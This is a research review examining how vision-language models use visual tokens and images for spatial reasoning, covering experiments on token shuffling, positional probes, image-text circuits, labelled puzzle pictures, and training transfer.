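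That is causal evidence that the distribution of attention affects spatial answers, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the images. On ordinary photographs, AdaptVis gained 0.6 to 9.9 points. Chen and colleagues also had to tune the factors on validation data, and the best values differed between datasets and prompts. Spreading attention usually helped on the simple images, while sharpening it helped on photographs. The benefit of sharpening fits *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025), which found that attention in Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed dispersed in complex scenes and linked this to errors.

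### What happens when visual tokens are shuffled?

A model can attend to the right object and still fail to locate it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the order of its visual tokens. They randomly shuffled the vision encoder's output tokens for each image before passing them to the language backbone.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
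|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2% | 77.35% | −0.85 points |
| POPE | 87.3% | 87.1% | −0.2 points |
| GQA | 61.36% | 58.62% | −2.74 points |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59% | 56.26% | −0.33 points |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", an unordered collection. But these benchmarks may not require much knowledge of position. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all 576 visual tokens averaged into one, accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%. A single averaged vector can't preserve much of a scene's layout, so most of the questions apparently didn't depend on layout.

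Their own spatial test is also evidence against a complete loss of position. It shows two to six coloured shapes and asks, for example, which colour is at the bottom of the image. A model that knew the colours but not their positions would guess correctly about 29% of the time, averaged over the different numbers of shapes. LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.6% on colour questions about position in the image, but only 37.0% on colour questions about the position of one shape relative to another.

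The backbone encodes order by rotating the vectors it compares through angles that depend on their positions. Qi and colleagues attribute the weak use of visual token order to the length of the visual vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, text vectors had lengths between about 0.3 and 1, while visual vectors ranged from about 10 to 1,000. Qi and colleagues argue that such long visual vectors would produce very large attention scores, so the model learns to reduce those scores. This leaves so little attention on the visual tokens that changing their positions makes hardly any difference.

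LLaVA-1.5's backbone rescales vectors before each attention step, so their original length can't affect the scores as directly as the argument requires. Length might still matter because each layer adds its update to the existing vector, and an update of a given size changes a longer vector proportionally less.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues retrained the model with the visual vectors scaled down to about the length of text vectors. Accuracy on their 3,000 spatial questions rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. The 2.7-point gain barely exceeds the 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, and that margin treats the questions as independent even though several share each image. When they also gave the backbone features from earlier layers of the vision encoder, accuracy reached 64.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the extra detail from the encoder.

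### Position stored in the background of an image

Shuffling visual tokens changes their order but not their vectors, so if the encoder has already stored an object's position in a token's vector, that information survives. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that encoders store position this way in five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families.

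The researchers showed the models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. First, they used patching to find out what information the model holds at the last position of the prompt, just before it answers. Suppose the correct answer is red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the third square is blue. In a second picture with other colours, the correct answer is black, the colour of the third square. They copied the vector at the last position from the run on the second picture into the run on the first.

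In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer after patching | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20 to 22 | Blue | The place of the target, "third" |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The colour of the target |

The model therefore works out which place in the row it needs before it retrieves the colour there.

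To find where this order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a vector. They trained it to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the object was in the first, second or third place, and it was almost always right on new images. Its predictions were also consistent for tokens that showed only background, forming strips across the image that each lined up with the nearest object.

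A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Cui and colleagues therefore swapped visual tokens between the left and right sides of pictures. The swapped squares had the same colour, so only information about position changed. The answer usually stayed the same when they swapped only the squares' tokens, but when they also swapped the tokens of the background strips, the model switched to the square on the other side. The model was evidently using position information from the background.

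The language backbone can partly replace this information. Cui and colleagues removed it by swapping in tokens from images that showed each square alone in the centre, and background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, and patching showed that between layers 11 and 20 the backbone had built its own representation of the order.

They also tried to correct mistakes on photographs by strengthening the probes' position signals in all visual tokens. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for changes in random directions. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the strength separately for each question, although they report that the gains persisted when they chose it on other data. The reported rise in accuracy, from 53% to 72% for Gemma and from 60% to 82% for Qwen, is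 about what the corrected failures alone would produce. That would require the intervention to have made almost no correct answers wrong, so the comparison with random directions is the better evidence.

This probably explains much of why shuffling did so little harm, though LLaVA-1.5 wasn't among the five models. It also makes a poor vision encoder a plausible cause of spatial errors. That fits the earlier result from *Lost in the Grid*, where training only the encoder and merger made a model much better at solving mazes from pictures. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) likewise improved scores on several spatial benchmarks by using different encoders and two-dimensional position codes.

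But identifying which of three objects comes first is much easier than locating one square among hundreds. A signal spread over broad strips could be enough for the first task but too coarse for the second. Cui and colleagues didn't test mazes or large grids, so we don't know how precisely the visual tokens encode a row and column.

### When do visual tokens come to resemble text?

The most direct test of translation compares an image with its text equivalent inside the same model. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* for Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They used five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, recalling facts, judging the mood of a scene, and naming an object's colour given its place in a row. Each task had an image version and a text version, which the models received in separate prompts.

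For each version, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and other components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. They measured this by replacing the activity of all other components with activity from a different prompt. They then divided each circuit into three parts, which process the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question, and the final position.

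The image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. But different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the circuits. Swapping the parts that handle the question or the final position did little harm, but swapping the parts that handle the data was as bad as using random components. This supports half of the translation hypothesis: the models process the image and the text differently at first, then use largely equivalent operations to answer.

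Nikankin and colleagues also measured when the visual and text representations converge. At each layer, they compared every visual token's vector with the vectors of the equivalent text and kept the highest similarity. The average of these maximums rose through the layers, but it became high only after most of the information had moved to later positions. They suggest that the visual tokens become useful too late.

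Back-patching, a form of activation patching, gives the model the later representations sooner. It saves the visual tokens' vectors from a late layer during one run on an image, then inserts them at an earlier layer in a second run. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text.

The gain was much smaller on the task closest to this subject, naming a colour from its place in a row:

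| Model | Text-only | Image-only | Change in image accuracy from back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8% | 74.2% | +0.6 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.1% | 46.0% | +1.5 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 77.4% | 80.6% | +4.0 points |

For Qwen and Gemma, back-patching closed only about 5% of the gap. Even these gains could be due to chance, because Nikankin and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best, apparently without checking it on separate questions. Pixtral gained the most, including 17.8 points on judging mood, the largest gain in any task. But it already did better from images than from text, so it had no gap to close.

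Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which could explain the improvement on images. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text prompts, and in about 79% of cases it helped less than it did on images. But some text scores were already above 97%, so they had little room to rise. The control makes extra computation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

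*Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that visual tokens already carry organized meaning when they enter the backbone, whereas text tokens acquire it gradually. It cites evidence that the initial visual vectors resemble text vectors from late layers more than those from early ones. This complicates the earlier idea that visual tokens start out far from text and approach it slowly. Comparing the two within the same layer would show low similarity at first partly because the text tokens haven't yet acquired that meaning. The back-patching gains would still need an explanation, but late translation of the image might not be the right one.

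Even where visual and text tokens converge, they do so only partly. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measured how much of each visual vector can be reconstructed from the prompt's text vectors. The share rose steadily with depth and reached about 21% in the last layer on POPE, compared with 0.7% expected by chance. The prompt's roughly 30 text tokens therefore couldn't account for most of the visual vector, although a longer text might account for more. The paper attributes the rise to text tokens collecting information from the image, so the text may be moving towards the image as much as the reverse.

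Together with the patching results from Cui and colleagues, this makes it unlikely that the models first turn the whole image into something like a written description, as a strict version of the translation hypothesis claims. The models use position information spread over background tokens, and a description would hardly mention the background. The results better fit a weaker version, in which visual information feeds into operations that the model also uses for text, but some of it arrives in a form that those operations use poorly. Models that write out a maze as a text grid before searching it do translate the image literally, but they do so in their output, which is weak evidence about their internal vectors.

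### Applying these findings to redundant images

Chen, Qi, Cui, Nikankin and their colleagues all measured how models use an image when the prompt doesn't also contain equivalent text, so their explanations for redundant images are extrapolated from image-only tasks. They also used small, mostly older models, because these measurements require access to a model's internal vectors.

Some of the numbers would almost certainly change if the prompt also described the image fully in text. Chen and colleagues' short questions contained only 30 to 40 text tokens, while a text maze can add hundreds. The image's share of attention could then fall just because attention is spread over more text tokens. The answer position could also get the same information from the text and rely less on the visual tokens.

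Activation patching could measure how much the model uses the image and the text. A researcher would take two mazes of the same size with different answers and give the model the first as both image and text. Copying in only the visual tokens' activations from the second maze would show how often the image changes the answer, and copying in only the text grid's activations would show the same for the text. Before the first layer, copying the visual tokens is equivalent to supplying a mismatched image. Repeating the test at later layers would also show the point at which the model has finished using the image, which the mismatched-image control can't show.

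Changing the order of the inputs could also help show where the interference arises. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that changing which tokens can exchange information can substantially affect performance. Since each position attends only to earlier ones, a picture placed after the text grid can't alter the grid's vectors. If accuracy still fell with this order, the interference would have to arise later, when the model processes the question or writes its answer. If accuracy fell only when the picture came first, the picture would more likely be changing how the model reads the text.

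## When does an image improve spatial reasoning?

SpatialEval found only weak signs that images help, such as GPT-4o's gains of up to 3 points. Several later studies report larger benefits, either from including an image in the prompt or from training the model on images. Such training can improve a model's answers even to questions that contain only text.

### Labels and coordinates on the picture

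In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly released VLMs on the 500 test boards from the SPaRC route puzzles, using both SPaRC's text grid and several picture versions. One version is the plain picture. Others mark the start and exit with an S and an E, number the rows and columns, or print the coordinates inside every cell. The most heavily labelled version prints the coordinates and replaces each symbol with a word, such as "star" for a star icon.

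| Model | Plain picture | Coordinates in cells | Coordinates and words | Text grid | Best labelled picture minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 38.0% | +10.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.2% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | +6.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 16.6% | +9.6 points |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.0% | 12.8% | 10.6% | 8.4% | +4.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.8% | −0.6 points |
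| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | −0.8 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.8 points |

All seven models scored lower from the plain picture than from text. The four strongest scored higher from the labeled picture than from text, and the 95% interval for each gain excludes zero. The other three stayed within 1 point of their text scores with the labeled picture, but they could hardly solve the puzzles in any format.

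The last column slightly favours the pictures because it uses each model's best-scoring labelled version. Using the version with coordinates in cells for every model still gives gains of 9.8, 6.1, 8.4 and 4.4 points. That version keeps the graphic symbols, so the words added only 0.6 points for Qwen 3.5 397B.

Much of the difficulty with the plain pictures was in finding the start and exit of the route. When asked to list what was on the board, Qwen 3.5 397B identified the exit correctly 48% of the time. Marking the start and exit raised its score on the puzzles from 14.4% to 32.6%. Numbering the rows and columns alone raised it only to 16.8%, but doing both raised it to 45.8%, probably because a correct answer needs the right start and exit and the right coordinates between them.

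It is harder to say why the labelled pictures beat the text, but one clue comes from the models' invalid routes. Averaged over the seven models, routes from text were more likely than routes from pictures to join the right start and exit and to have no breaks. But only 52.9% of routes from text stayed off the cells that hold symbols, where the line may not go, compared with 60.0% to 68.1% for the different kinds of picture. Seeing the board in two dimensions may make it easier to tell where the line can run.

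The coordinates could also explain the gain, because a model can copy them from the labelled picture but has to work them out by counting in the text grid. A text version with coordinates beside every cell would show whether the picture adds anything beyond them. The instructions may matter too, since a reworded text prompt had earlier helped o4-mini on SPaRC. The paper prints only the prompts for the picture conditions, so readers can't compare them with the text prompt.

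Not every model that can solve some of the puzzles gets this benefit. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 10.0% of the puzzles from text but only 1.2% from the most heavily labelled pictures. GLM 4.6V, which performs about as well from text, did better with those pictures than without them.

Kaesberg and colleagues report no results with both the picture and the text grid, although one of their prompts has a slot for a text description. The 48.4% is therefore an image-only score. Their boards are still promising for testing whether a redundant image helps. Qwen 3.5 397B solved 52 more puzzles from the labelled pictures than from text, so adding the pictures could correct more of its text-based answers than it could make wrong.

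### A spatial layout without pixels

If the labelled pictures help because they make positions explicit, a text that does the same should also help. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) tested this in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* using StepGame, a set of short stories about where things are. A story might say that Y is to the lower right of L and that D is to the upper right of L. The question asks for the relation between two of the objects, and answering it may require combining up to ten stated relations.

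A language model extracted the relations from each story. A program then placed the objects in rows and columns, and the model answered from the resulting text grid. In the version shown here, the grid contains only the objects the model selected as relevant to the question.

| Model | Story, 1 relation | Grid, 1 relation | Story, 10 relations | Grid, 10 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 93% | 92% | 27% | 82% |
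| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 92% | 58% | 84% |

When the story had a single relation, the grid didn't help, and GPT-5.1 did 7 points worse with it. Such a story already states the answer, while the grid may contain errors from the extraction step. With ten relations, the grid raised accuracy by 26 to 55 points.

None of this involves an image, so a layout can help a model without any visual tokens. But the program that places the ten objects in a grid also does the hard part of the question, which is combining the relations between them. The model then only has to compare two positions.

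The other formats in the study support this explanation. A plain list of the extracted relations, which leaves the chaining to the model, did worse on average than the story for all three models. Numerical coordinates, which a constraint solver worked out in advance, did almost as well as the grid:

| Model | Story | List of relations | Coordinates | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 44.7% | 42.1% | 82.3% | 86.7% |
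| Qwen3-32B | 67.0% | 60.6% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.5% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

These are averages over all ten chain lengths. Most of the gain seems to come from giving the model positions that are already worked out, whether as a grid or as pairs of numbers.

For GPT-5.1, the strongest model, more reasoning in words worked nearly as well as an image. A prompting method that makes the model explore several lines of reasoning brought it to 86.0%. With 1,250 questions, the difference from 88.1% could be due to chance. The same method brought Qwen3-32B to only 68.0%.

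Rajpal and colleagues also tested models on ReSQ, a set of 610 questions about descriptions written by people. For these questions, a language model rather than a program built the grids. Qwen3-32B scored 79.8% with its own grids and 80.3% with the original text, while GPT-5.1 gained about 3 points with its own grids. The StepGame results would lead us to expect a small effect, because ReSQ questions need at most two relations. For the same reason, the ReSQ results don't show how well models can construct a useful layout for a long chain.

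A picture of a map also shows positions that are already worked out, so it should help most when answering from the text alone takes a long chain of steps. SpatialEval was poorly suited to showing this benefit because most of the direction questions in the sample examined earlier needed only one stated relation, and even a correct layout does little for those. Adding pictures of the StepGame grids to the stories would be a better test.

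### Finding a rule in pictures and applying it in text

In the StepGame experiment, the grid already showed information that the model had to work out from the story. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) allow a cleaner comparison, because the picture and the text show the same grid. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

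Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, split the task in two. The model first looked at the example pairs and described the rule in words. Then it received the rule with the grids and produced the output. They varied the format of the grids in each step:

| Model | One step, all text | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied to images |
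|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0% | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.25% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The third and fourth columns isolate the effect of the image on finding the rule. Both split the task into two steps and apply the rule in text, so the extra step can't explain the difference between them. Using images raised scores by 3.0, 3.5 and 3.0 points. (The running text puts both of Gemini's scores 2 points higher, but the difference is the same.) Splitting the task without using images raised scores by only 0.25 points for Gemini and o4-mini.

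Applying the rule to images instead of text lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to models reading cells imprecisely. In a picture of a 20-by-20 grid, a model often confuses a cell with its neighbours, and one wrong cell makes the whole output wrong. A description of the rule, such as "all shapes rotate 90 degrees clockwise", depends less on single cells.

The losses are much better established than the gains. All the scores are multiples of 0.25, which would fit a set of 400 puzzles. In a set that size, a gain of 3 points is only 12 puzzles. If errors in the two formats are unrelated, the 95% margin of error for Gemini and o4-mini is about 7 points. The margin is probably smaller because the same puzzles appear in both conditions. All three models also changed in the same direction, but the evidence that images help models find the rule is still only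 suggestive.

Images could plausibly improve spatial reasoning because a picture keeps vertical neighbours together. This can matter a lot, since GPT-4's performance had earlier fallen sharply on ARC puzzles whose objects ran down the columns. Zhang and colleagues transposed the grids and report that the rules models found from pictures hardly changed.

They also used pictures to check answers. After the model produced an output in text, they drew it and asked the model whether it matched the pattern in the example pictures. If the answer was no, the model tried again in text with that feedback. With both uses of pictures, o4-mini scored 4.5 points higher than the text-only baseline. Finding the rule from images accounts for 3.25 of those points, which would leave about 1.25, or five puzzles, for the checking.

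Zhang and colleagues compared checking with an image to checking in text, which also allows extra attempts but often failed to help or made the results worse. So the extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain.

The pictures used for checking are redundant, since the model has already worked with the same grids as text. They come in a separate step that asks whether the output looks right, whereas in the usual test a picture appears beside the text and the model has to work out what to use it for. With checking, the model still writes its output from text, so pictures are not used in the step where they did the most harm.

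### Training a model to turn pictures into text

A model may also get more from a picture after suitable training. In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM with an eight-billion-parameter language backbone on tasks that exist as both pictures and text. They then tested it on harder versions to see whether it had learned a method that carries over.

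The easiest task is to read out the numbers in a table, row by row, from one cell to another. The model trained on sequences of 5 to 10 numbers and was then tested on sequences of 25 to 30. With the same number of training examples, it got 80% of the long sequences right when trained and tested on text tables, but only 20% when trained and tested on pictures.

Park and colleagues tried several ways to close this gap. Training the model on a mixture of text and picture examples helped less than training it to write out the table from the picture before solving the task. But writing out the table tripled the length of the responses. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of example kept most of the benefit, and the model could then usually answer without writing out the table.

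Three other tasks were too hard for this approach:

- Table Readout uses a winding path through the table, with an average length of 12 numbers in the simple version and 35 in the hard one.
- Grid Navigation asks for a route that collects objects and avoids obstacles, and the hard version has more kinds of both.
- Visual Analogy asks which of four pictures completes a pattern, and the hard version combines shapes and relations in ways that the training examples don't.

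When the model trained only on simple examples, it got no more than 25% of the hard ones right in either format. Park and colleagues then added hard examples as text, but never as pictures. They also tried a short first phase in which the model learned to write out simple pictures as text. These are the results on hard pictures after 120,000 training examples:

| Task | Simple examples only | With hard text examples | With hard text examples and a first phase of writing out pictures |
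|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | at most 25% | 64% | 76% |
| Grid Navigation | at most 25% | 92% | 96% |
| Visual Analogy | at most 25% | 35% | 56% |

The model had never trained on a hard picture, so it must have carried over what it learned from hard text. Measurements during training suggest that simple pictures were enough to teach it to write out hard ones, since it became equally good at this with or without the hard text examples. Without those examples, however, it lacked the ability to solve the harder problem afterwards.

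Writing out the picture could still help at test time. The model without the first phase scored 20 to 30 points lower on Table Readout and Visual Analogy than a model trained to always write out the picture. Prompting it to do so closed the gap. The model with the first phase did about as well without that prompt.

Park and colleagues describe this as internalizing the conversion. The result shows that the model no longer needs to output a full transcription, but not that a text version exists inside the model. The model still had to write out its reasoning steps, and training it without them failed. In Table Readout, the answer is a list of cells read from the picture, so the output still includes some transcription.

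Labels on the picture can make training more effective too. Kaesberg and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on 500 SPaRC puzzles with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for valid routes. Before training, the model solved 1.4% of the test puzzles, both from plain pictures and from the most heavily labelled ones. It solved 0.8% after training on plain pictures and 5.2% after training on labelled ones, still below the 7.8% it scored from text without this training.

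These experiments show how a model can learn to use a picture that replaces the text, but not whether the trained models would also gain from a picture beside the text. Park and colleagues found that learning can also carry over in the other direction, from pictures to text. The transfer was even stronger when they trained the model on hard pictures and tested it on hard text.

### Pictures in training, text in the test

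Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of transfer on a larger scale in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text and image-text documents. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, they replaced every visual token with the same contentless padding vector. Both models received the same captions and sequences of the same length, so only the content of the images differed. In SpatialEval's comparison of VLMs with their backbones, other things differed too.

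They then tested the models on fifteen spatial benchmarks with text alone. The largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, averaged 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% when trained with padding. On fifteen tests of general language ability, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 46.3% and 45.8%. Training with images therefore seems to have improved the model's spatial reasoning even when the input is only text.

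The size of the benefit is uncertain. From the smallest of the six model sizes to the largest, the differences were 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points, with no steady rise. In 13 measurements of the largest pair during training, the model with images was slightly behind three times, and its average lead was 1.9 points, less than half its final lead.

The lead was most consistent on tasks that require keeping track of where things are. It averaged 2.9 points over the 13 measurements for locating objects, 3.0 for navigation and 5.2 for planning how to stack blocks. For spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average lead was within 0.6 points of zero.

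Blocksworld, a block-stacking test, has a large influence on the overall average because it is the only test in one of the six task groups. At the next-to-last measurement, the model with images led by 16 points on Blocksworld and would have had no overall lead without that test. At the end of training, however, the model with images led in all six groups.

Two of the fifteen benchmarks come from SpatialEval. On the text mazes, the final scores were 50.7% with images and 46.4% with padding. On the text maps, they were 33.3% with images and 31.9% with padding. The maze scores varied widely during training. At three successive measurements, the model with padding scored 35.2%, 23.1% and 38.5%. Some of this variation may come from changes in the model's default answer to the yes-or-no question about the exit.

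Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference could come from random variation between training runs. Retraining the smaller pairs from different random starting points would show how large that variation is and take relatively little compute.
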